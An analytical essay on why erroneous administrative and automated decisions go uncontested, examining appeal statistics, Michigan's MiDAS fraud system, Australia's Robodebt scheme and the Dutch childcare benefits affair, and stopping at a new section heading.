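*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022) is a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It used a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. The report estimated that 13%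 of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

In a second sample, of 250 refusals to pay for treatment, 18% were mistaken. Some of the mistakes came from staff who overlooked a document, and others from systems that the insurer had not programmed or updated correctly. The study did not measure separate error rates for software and people. It also covered only one week at 15 insurers, so it can't establish the error rate for the whole programme, let alone for the tools insurers use now.

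The sample allows a rough comparison with appeals from the same year. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won a little over 80% of the time, so appeals overturned about 6% of all denials. From those figures alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from 6% to more than 98%. In the sample, 13% of denials were wrong, far below the overturn rate on appeal. Even if every overturned denial was wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong denials.

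## Why do people leave wrong decisions uncontested?

Someone who loses money to a wrong decision has to see that it harmed her, hold somebody else responsible and ask for a remedy to contest it. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. They argued that most people drop out early. Some don't recognise the harm, some don't think anyone is at fault, and some complain to friends but never to the body responsible, so courts and tribunals have no record of any of them.

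People can fail to name even a serious harm. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to expect to have trouble breathing after ten years, and began to claim compensation only when they stopped seeing this as normal. The cleaner may likewise see a smaller payment as normal.

Blaming fails when people hold themselves responsible. If the agency writes that the cleaner's income was too high, she may assume she filled in a form incorrectly. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages after police strip-searched her over a traffic citation. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but hearing that someone had won seems to have turned their shame into a grievance.

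Later research suggests the process is less orderly. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the 1980 framework, finds that the people and institutions around someone strongly affect whether a problem becomes a legal dispute. For example, the cleaner is more likely to object if she happens to mention the missing money to a friend who once won an appeal.

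Surveys of legal need also suggest that many people never get as far as considering the cost of an appeal. In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (2014), a survey of a mid-sized American city, Rebecca Sandefur found that people often attributed their civil legal problems to bad luck or God's plan. When people sought no outside help, cost was a factor in only 17% of cases.

### What it costs to object

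People who do recognise a mistake still have to deal with the agency. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the costs of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

For the cleaner, the learning costs include working out what the letter means, who hears appeals and when the deadline is. Some organisations make this very hard. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Many of the 230 who had appealed against a moderation decision had trouble doing so, often because the platform gave them no instructions.

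Compliance costs are the forms, phone calls, documents and hours away from work. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people often can't pay a lawyer, that free legal services have very limited capacity, and that appeals take time from jobs and caring for relatives. Old decisions are harder to contest. To disprove a claim about her wages six years ago, the cleaner might have to find payslips before the deadline, even though she has thrown them away and the employer has closed.

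Contesting a decision can bring stress, stigma and fear. The cleaner still relies on the agency for her next fortnight's payment, and she may worry that an objection will make officials look for other problems in her file. Even if she is wrong, that worry may keep her from objecting.

Better letters can remove some of these obstacles. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tested this with the US tax authority on 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015) reports that another letter prompted many of them to claim, and that simpler wording and a more prominent statement of the amount prompted more of them to do so. Attempts to reduce stigma or the perceived burden of applying made no such difference. But these people only had to accept money that the tax authority was offering them.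 Someone who appeals has to tell an agency that it is wrong, so the experiment can't show how many more appeals a clearer letter would produce.

### The low-stakes paradox

Suppose that contesting a decision costs a person 150 dollars in time and worry. If she weighs this against what she could recover, she will contest only if:

chance of winning × amount lost > 150 dollars

An error below 150 dollars isn't worth contesting, even if she is certain to win. If she has an 80% chance of winning, the threshold rises to 187.50 dollars.

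Now suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions of three sizes, and that everyone notices the error and would win an appeal. (All these figures are invented.)

| Loss per person | Wrong decisions | Total loss | Worth contesting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 600 | 30,000 dollars | no |
| 200 dollars | 300 | 60,000 dollars | yes |
| 1,000 dollars | 100 | 100,000 dollars | yes |

Overall, appeals correct 400 of the 1,000 errors and recover 84% of the money. However, an agency that automates only low-stakes decisions would automate the ones in the top row, where appeals correct none of the errors. The rule requires low stakes and a way to reverse mistakes, but people have less reason to ask for a reversal when the stakes are lower.

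If the errors are unrelated, a defender of the rule could rightly argue that people shouldn't appeal, since nobody should spend 150 dollars to recover 50. But if all 600 small errors come from the same fault, a single appeal costing 150 dollars could lead the agency to repay 30,000. An appeal on behalf of the whole group would be well worth making, but no individual in it has enough reason to make one.

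The paradox is weaker for losses that recur. The cleaner has little reason to contest one payment that is 40 dollars short, but she loses 1,040 dollars if the error lasts a year. Some people will also appeal on principle, and agencies can make appeals easier. If the cleaner could correct the record in a two-minute call, even a single 40-dollar shortfall would be worth the trouble.

### Michigan's fraud system

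Cost doesn't fully explain why people leave wrong decisions uncontested, because even large demands can go mostly unchallenged. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded thousands of dollars, and sometimes tens of thousands, from people it accused of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Only about 7% of the cases it later counted had gone through an appeal.

The accusations came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared employers' records with what people had told the agency when they claimed unemployment benefits. If the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, people had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they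 had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. It had also suggested redesigning the questionnaire so that people would not think a reply was voluntary. The form the agency adopted contained no warning that silence would count as fraud. But CSG had also suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud.

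Many accusations came from averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for seven weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining six weeks. The average over all 13 weeks is $700 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming benefits.

The agency posted many questionnaires and decisions to people's online accounts, which they had little reason to open once they stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits.

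Paper letters could also fail to arrive. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, and in 2016 even the letter about its reconsideration of her case was returned as undeliverable. Mendyk acknowledged that she should have updated her address. She said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, but later signed a settlement admitting fraud.

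InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also used the system to look back six years, to claims from as early as 2007. After that long, addresses were more likely to be out of date and payslips to be missing.

People who did open the letters got two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the recipient had acted intentionally. People had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, and the notices didn't mention that a judge could accept a late appeal for good cause. After the 30 days, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If people didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later ruled that the forms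 did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

Appealing was also slow. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) showed that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A lawyer told the station that people took time off work for hearings that ended in a dismissal. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a second audit, released in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

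### What Michigan found when it looked again

To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and re-examine the findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results, which are unusually valuable because the agency checked every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

| Who made the original finding | Uncontested findings | Reversed on review |
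|---|---|---|
| software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| all | 62,784 | 70% |

An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of computer-decided cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported in January. The 85% figure is better because it covers all such cases.

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports 43,928 reversed fraud findings. The agency had resolved another 4,955 cases through appeals. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, they corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings that eventually came to light.

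The 70% is the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who owed nothing was probably much lower. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have owed some money, but not the penalty. It is less clear how many of the findings based on averaged wages were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of reversals to averaging, in an interim count of cases with some staff involvement. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed the method, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of these people may really have worked while claiming benefits.

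Appeals did not stop the system either. The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the Department of Labor formally concluded that automatic decisions violated federal regulations. One of the agency's lawyers testified to having recommended against the fraud rules earlier, without success. The agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to figures that MIRS News Service attributes to the state legislature's House Fiscal Agency.

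Some people did not collect their money even after the agency had cleared them. In February 2019, the State of Michigan asked the public to help find about 500 residents who had not claimed their refunds (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). These residents no longer had to prove anything, so small claims or difficult appeals can't fully explain why they hadn't come forward. Presumably many had moved or did not know about the money.

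### Bauserman's seven years

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Bauserman protested online and on time, as the system required. The agency forwarded the protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took Bauserman's tax refund anyway. In September it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money.

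Teddy Broe, another claimant, missed the deadline because the notices had gone to an online account that Broe no longer used. The agency took Broe's tax refunds in May 2015 and at first rejected the appeal as late. It reversed the decision in November and repaid Broe too.

Bauserman sued in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in the same situation, arguing that the agency had taken people's property without due process. The case then spent years on whether it could go ahead:

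- In 2017, the Michigan Court of Appeals threw it out as too late.
- In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit ran from the date when the agency took someone's property, not from the date of its decision. Bauserman and Broe could continue, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had still missed the limit.
- In July 2022, the same court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy existed.

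Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement, objected that the majority had replaced an older test for such claims without being asked to. She would have denied damages under the older test. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true. That October, Michigan's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement.

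### Who stays silent

Felstiner and colleagues suspected that inequality has its greatest effect before anyone files a claim. If so, free lawyers and lower court fees mainly help people who have already recognised a grievance. They cite a study of a prepaid legal plan in which new members were more likely to use the service if they had consulted a lawyer before.

Poverty can give people more reason to contest a wrong decision while making it harder to do so. Forty dollars matters more to the cleaner than to a well-paid office worker, but she may lose wages to phone the agency, while the office worker can probably call during paid hours. The cleaner is also less likely to have a friend who is a lawyer. Landau and colleagues conclude that low-income people find it especially difficult to contest government decisions. In Michigan, people who had moved or stopped using their online accounts were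 also at a disadvantage, whatever their income.

### When silence means that nothing is wrong

Many people leave a decision uncontested because it was right, or because they know they have lost something but the loss is too small to bother with. Michigan offers some support for this. Reviewers upheld 30% of the uncontested fraud findings, and 56% of those in which an investigator had taken part. In the interim count, the agency owed no refund in 87% of the reversed cases, often because it had never collected anything, so some of the accused may have seen no urgent reason to act.

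The more often people contest wrong decisions, the more reassured an agency can be when a decision goes uncontested. Suppose 10% of an agency's decisions are wrong, and 2% of people with correct decisions contest them. If 80% of people with wrong decisions contest them, only about 2% of the uncontested decisions are wrong, and the agency can reasonably be reassured. If only 5% do, 9.7% of the uncontested decisions are wrong, almost the same as the 10% among all decisions.

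## How did appeals fail to stop Robodebt?

On 8 March 2017, an Australian tribunal ruled that the government could not prove a benefit recipient's debt by spreading a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight. The government followed the ruling in that one case but went on calculating other people's debts the same way until November 2019. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The people it pursued could appeal, and hundreds won, but the government stopped only after two people went to the Federal Court.

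Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* covers the individual chapters. Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services ran it and paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services handled benefits law and policy.

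### How averaging produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Human Services compared the fortnightly earnings that recipients had declared with the totals that employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often a whole year. Michigan's fraud system also used this method, called income averaging.

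For example, a student earns 13,000 dollars between July and December, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and then stops work. From January to June, the student receives a benefit and correctly declares no income. The system averages the 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so it treats the student as earning 500 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits.

Suppose people can earn 300 dollars a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. (These rules are invented to keep the sum simple.) The system then calculates:

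overpayment per fortnight = (500 − 300) × 0.5 = 100 dollars

debt = 100 × 13 = 1,300 dollars

The student actually owes nothing. Human Services could also add a 10% penalty, which would raise the demand to 1,430 dollars.

A second student who earned 500 dollars every fortnight of the year but declared nothing really would owe 1,300 dollars for the same six months on benefits. The tax office has the same total for both students, so nobody can tell them apart without payslips or similar records.

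Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, Human Services used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

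In 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual amounts, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but Human Services had it before the scheme began.

### What Robodebt changed

Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's for years. The Royal Commission identified five differences between the earlier practice and Robodebt:

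| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office data | a reason to look into a case | enough to establish a debt |
| Burden of proof | officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required details from the employer | the recipient had to disprove the figure |
| Averaging | in limited circumstances, often by agreement | automatic unless the department accepted other information |
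| Who did the work | compliance officers | an online system, with as little staff contact as possible |
| Period | one year at a time | about five years back |

The second change mattered most for appeals. An officer could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, but a recipient could only ask. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients didn't want a former employer to know they had been on benefits. The Human Services website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the department now wanted evidence from up to five years earlier.

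Taking officers out of the process let Human Services check far more people. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. In September 2016, after a limited release whose last stage involved about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, a rate of about a million a year.

The government had based its savings forecast on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. But a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment, as the first student's case shows. The Royal Commission also thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money already. If so, many of the extra notices went to people who owed little or nothing.

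### Most people never answered

Human Services tried the new approach on about 2,600 people in May and June 2015, using staff while the online system was still under development. Only about 40% made contact, far fewer than the budget forecast had assumed. Because the department averaged the income of people who didn't respond, the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of reviews at full scale would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager blocked it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether the department head learned of the results another way.

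People had ordinary reasons for not replying. Human Services wrote to the postal addresses and online accounts it had on file, which could be years out of date. Many recipients had moved, or had left benefits and stopped checking their accounts. Others got the letter but did not understand what they had to do.

The department also made it harder to reply by phone. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, staff used "behavioural insights" to design the letters and left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website. The projected savings depended on people responding online.

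Replying online didn't always help either. The initial letter told people to check and confirm their employer's name and their total earnings. Many did so because the total was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would average it. The first student could have received a debt of $1,300 by truthfully confirming earnings of $13,000. The debt notice did not explain the calculation.

By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system. Some first heard about their debt from a debt collector. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began taking money out of their payments.

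Human Services instead cited the share of its letters that had ended in a debt, which was about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016. Critics called the remainder a "20 per cent error rate". Neither figure measures accuracy. If a person never opened the letter, the system averaged their income and raised a debt if the result was high enough, and that debt counted towards the 80%. As with Michigan's fraud findings, the department could increase its success rate by reaching fewer people.

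Staff might have caught some of these errors without waiting for an appeal. In January 2017, a Centrelink whistle-blower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and later wrote directly to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with what either Taylor or the whistle-blower had said.

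In 2017, the government paused averaging for some unfinished reviews and required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. But it kept the method, and over the next three financial years Human Services still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. Adding a human made little difference because that person's job was to apply the same faulty rule.

### One case at a time

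Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit cases at two levels. At the first level, hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its rulings. Either side could appeal to the second level, where rulings were public.

Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled on 8 March 2017 that averaged tax data could not by itself prove an overpayment. Carney directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which the department had the legal power to obtain. Carney made four more rulings against Robodebt that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, and learned in September that the government would not renew the tribunal appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence that the government had done this to prevent scrutiny.

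Other tribunal members reached the same conclusion. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, Australia's minister for government services, cited the Royal Commission's count of 424 cases that went against averaging. The Canberra Times gives 431, along with 114 rulings that accepted it. The Royal Commission corrected its report four days after publishing it, which may explain the small difference. In *Unraveling Robodebt*, Carney (2023) counts only 220 first-level rulings that found the debts invalid, possibly because he used a stricter definition. On either of the higher counts, about four in five of the rulings that took a position on averaging rejected it. The Royal Commission also found that the 114 rulings accepting averaging were made without considering the relevant law.

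Human Services could have accepted these rulings and stopped averaging, or sought an appeal to the second level. Instead, it followed the tribunal's instructions in each case, usually by getting better evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging other people's. Yet the law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal rulings. Human Services was supposed to refer any ruling with a significant legal point to Social Services, but it did not refer one on the lawfulness of averaging until mid-2018.

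The department's own lawyers had found no grounds to appeal Carney's first ruling. The government suggested it had also wanted to spare recipients another hearing, but the Royal Commission treated this explanation with some cynicism. When Human Services considered a ruling from May 2018, an internal memo noted that an appeal would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the "whole approach" of the online system. Social Services dropped that appeal.

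Fixing individual cases also made financial sense for Human Services. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly $1,960 each. If a typical appeal was worth about that much, the department could concede it for around $2,000, whereas a public defeat would threaten every debt based on averaging. The government later wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. An agency that wants to keep its system will therefore concede each appeal, and the person who gets the money back usually has no reason to continue. Small stakes also discourage people from appealing in the first place.

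The tribunal didn't publish the rulings, so other recipients could not cite them. Human Services also didn't tell other tribunal members about the rulings or about its decision not to appeal them. Members therefore kept disagreeing about averaging, and Human Services used their disagreement as a reason to ignore the rulings against it. The Royal Commission found that the department had breached its duty to help the tribunal reach the right decision.

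Ordinary overload may explain some of the failure. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, testified that she had never read the key 2017 ruling and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). The Royal Commission was not persuaded, because Bundy had a list of the Robodebt cases and this one was obviously important. But it also found that neither department had a system for reviewing rulings together and drawing lessons from them.

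Appeals did have one indirect effect. In 2018, another tribunal member relied on an article by Carney to rule against averaging, which prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine what someone was entitled to. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and Human Services continued to average incomes for more than a year.

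### Masterton and Amato

The Federal Court was a greater threat to the scheme because it could rule publicly on whether averaging was legal. Madeleine Masterton applied to the court in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated her debt within days. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not show that Masterton owed anything, because her income had varied from fortnight to fortnight.

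The department used other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, hoping that the case would end, instead of defending averaging in court. According to Carney, the government cancelled the debt in May, just as the case was about to be heard, which left the court with no live dispute to decide.

Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June 2019, and the government cancelled her debt too. But it had already collected money from her and, as Carney explains, would not agree to pay interest on it, so the case could continue. If the government had offered full redress, including the interest, her case might have ended like the first.

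Meanwhile, the government had asked the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, for an opinion. The opinion, which arrived on 24 September 2019, was that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The responsible minister did not hear of it until 29 October.

The government settled Amato's case in November, and the court declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. On 19 November, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone.

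Recipients began a class action the same day, which the government settled a year later. In May 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and it closed the scheme that June. It had expected the scheme to save $4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that it had saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of $565 million. At least in this case, repairing mistakes afterwards was not a cheap alternative to checking decisions first, contrary to the assumption behind the reversibility rule.

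### Fewer than one in a thousand

In 2018, when the scheme was still running, Human Services defended it by pointing to the small number of successful appeals. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) reports the figures officials gave a Senate committee. Between July 2016 and March 2018, 450 people appealed to the tribunal. It decided 416 cases, setting aside 141 debts, changing 10 and leaving 265 as they were.

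Rachel Siewert, a Greens senator, argued that if a third of appeals succeeded, other debts might be wrong too. A spokeswoman for the department replied that the debts set aside were less than 0.1% of completed reviews that had ended in a debt (SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*). She added that people could give the tribunal new evidence, so a successful appeal did not necessarily mean the department had made a mistake.

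The spokeswoman's arithmetic was probably right, since 141 is less than 0.1% of any number above 141,000. But the figure counts every debt that nobody appealed as correct, and Human Services had known since its 2015 pilot that most people might not even answer the first letter.

Her point about new evidence was fair for some cases, but it was no reason to dismiss a ruling that averaging doesn't prove a debt, because that ruling applies equally to people who never find their old payslips.

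Two years later, the government gave up all the debts based on averaging. It had used averaging in at least 52% of debts in each financial year from mid-2017, so it dropped more than half of the debts from those years. That is over 500 times the share the department had cited, and also more than Siewert's "one in three".

Some recipients whose debts were cancelled had been overpaid, but the government cancelled the debts because it could not show by how much. The 0.1% figure is still indefensible as a measure of accuracy, because 95% of the averaged debts in the department's own 2014 comparison differed from the manual results.

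Carney counts 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, and calculates that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the debts. The tribunal made 424 rulings against averaging, about one for every 1,900 unlawful debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that a right to individual review could do nothing against such a large and systemic failure.

### Were the officials to blame, or the criterion?

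A supporter of the reversibility rule could reasonably object that Robodebt is an unfair test, because the scheme was unlawful from the beginning and officials hid the evidence. Social Services' lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the minister that the plan would need new legislation. But the version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said the department would not change how it assessed income.

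Officials then misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who began investigating in early 2017. Social Services obtained a new legal opinion supporting averaging and at first sent the Ombudsman only that. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this for the next two years. In 2019, the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report after the head of Human Services objected to it.

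The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and confirmed some, but not all, of the alleged misconduct. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

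A supporter of the rule could also say that Robodebt was never low-stakes. Many demands were for thousands of dollars, and the recipients were often poor or ill. The objection is good, but it depends on who judges the stakes. Human Services could have described each debt as a moderate sum that people could repay in instalments and get back if they won an appeal. An agency under pressure to save billions has a strong reason to see the debts that way.

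The concealment largely explains how the scheme got through Cabinet and survived the Ombudsman's investigation. If Social Services had given the Ombudsman the 2014 advice promptly and honestly, Robodebt might have ended in 2017. In the class action, a Federal Court judge quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them. On this view, the appeals process worked, because the tribunal identified the central error within about six months of the full launch.

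But even an honest department with a lawful scheme could have had the first failure and not reached 60% of the people in the pilot. Human Services had old addresses, its letters were confusing, and many former recipients thought they had finished with Centrelink. An honest department would have had less excuse for omitting the phone number, although Human Services left it out to save money rather than to hide legal advice.

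Even if the officials had been honest and Parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, the first student would still have received a demand for 1,300 dollars. Depending on the law's wording, the student might have won an appeal by producing payslips, but the tribunal could no longer have ruled that averaging was not enough proof. A student without payslips would have lost. Making the scheme lawful would have removed the best argument against it without making the debts more accurate.

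The officials who ignored the tribunal also relied on arrangements that were not specific to Robodebt. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings in benefit cases, and each ruling directly settled only one person's debt. A recipient who won could not make Human Services apply the same reasoning to anyone else. Each debt was reversible in the narrow sense that somebody could cancel it, but the department could keep using the method that produced the debts for as long as it wanted.

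A separate dispute suggests that individual appeals can be slow to settle a question common to many cases, even when the disagreement is in the open. It concerns income apportionment, a method of allocating earnings to fortnights for benefits paid before 7 December 2020. According to a notice from the Administrative Review Tribunal (2024), the method affected many recipients, and many of them sought review. Four years after that period, first-level rulings still conflicted over whether the government had interpreted the law correctly.

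## Do reviewers correct the errors that are brought to them?

Australian tribunal members spotted the flaw in Robodebt, and the government ignored them. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the reviewers made the mistake themselves. Parents took their objections to the benefits office, then to a district court, and then to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government. Until October 2019, the Council of State accepted that the office could reclaim a whole year's benefit because a parent couldn't prove one small payment.

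### Dutch parents who appealed and lost

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. A benefits office within the tax administration pays the state's share in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, when parents may have to show what they paid.

Suppose that childcare costs 10,000 euros a year, of which the benefit covers 90% and the parents owe 1,000 euros. They have receipts for only half of their own share, so they can prove payments of 9,500 euros in total. (These figures are invented.) If the benefit depended on the costs they could prove, they would have to pay back:

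9,000 − (90% × 9,500) = 450 euros

The office instead took an all-or-nothing approach. Parents who had not proved that they had paid their full contribution had no right to any benefit for that year, so these parents would owe 9,000 euros, which they had already spent on childcare.

The office inferred this rule from legislation that required people to repay an overpayment in full. The Council of State agreed in the early 2010s, and also held that the office could not reduce a repayment because of hardship. A few district judges tried a milder reading, but most followed the higher court.

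On 23 October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position in two rulings. It decided that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved, and could recover less than the full amount if full recovery would be disproportionate. The wording of the law had not changed, but a parent who lost in 2015 could have won in 2020 with the same receipts.

This is a problem for anyone who uses appeal statistics to measure accuracy. Before the change, each appeal a parent lost counted as a decision that an independent court had checked and found correct. A low overturn rate can mean that the decisions are good or that the reviewer and the agency share a mistake.

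Three Dutch reports examined the courts' part in this. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), by a parliamentary committee, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed Parliament, the government and the administrative courts, and said the courts had neglected their task of protecting individuals. The Council of State reviewed its own rulings in 2021 and concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), by a later parliamentary inquiry into anti-fraud policy, found that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

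The branches had also given each other reasons not to act. Officials could say that the highest court had approved their approach, and the court could say that Parliament had wanted strict rules. Some families had lost their homes before anyone gave way.

### What the Dutch software did

From 2013, the benefits office used a model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Software did not decide that parents had to repay everything, though the affair often appears in lists of AI scandals.

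Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials did not learn why the model had given someone a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

Other parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement, when the office investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud and stopped payments to their clients. The Dutch National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) examined how the office had treated 232 such families, and recommended an apology and compensation.

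Picking applications at random would have distributed the checks more fairly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the full 9,000 euros. If the office had kept the model but applied a proportional rule, the same parent would have been selected unfairly but owed 450 euros. The model therefore influenced which parents were harmed, but the severity of the harm depended largely on the law and how it was interpreted.

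Appeals were poorly suited to revealing the model's role. The judge had to decide whether the parent had proved the payments, and could do so without knowing that a risk score existed. Even a parent who won would not have learned why the office had chosen their file. The affair is therefore strong evidence about the limits of review but weaker evidence about automated decisions, because an official usually handled the case after the model scored it and before the office demanded money.

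### An algorithm that assessors may not overrule

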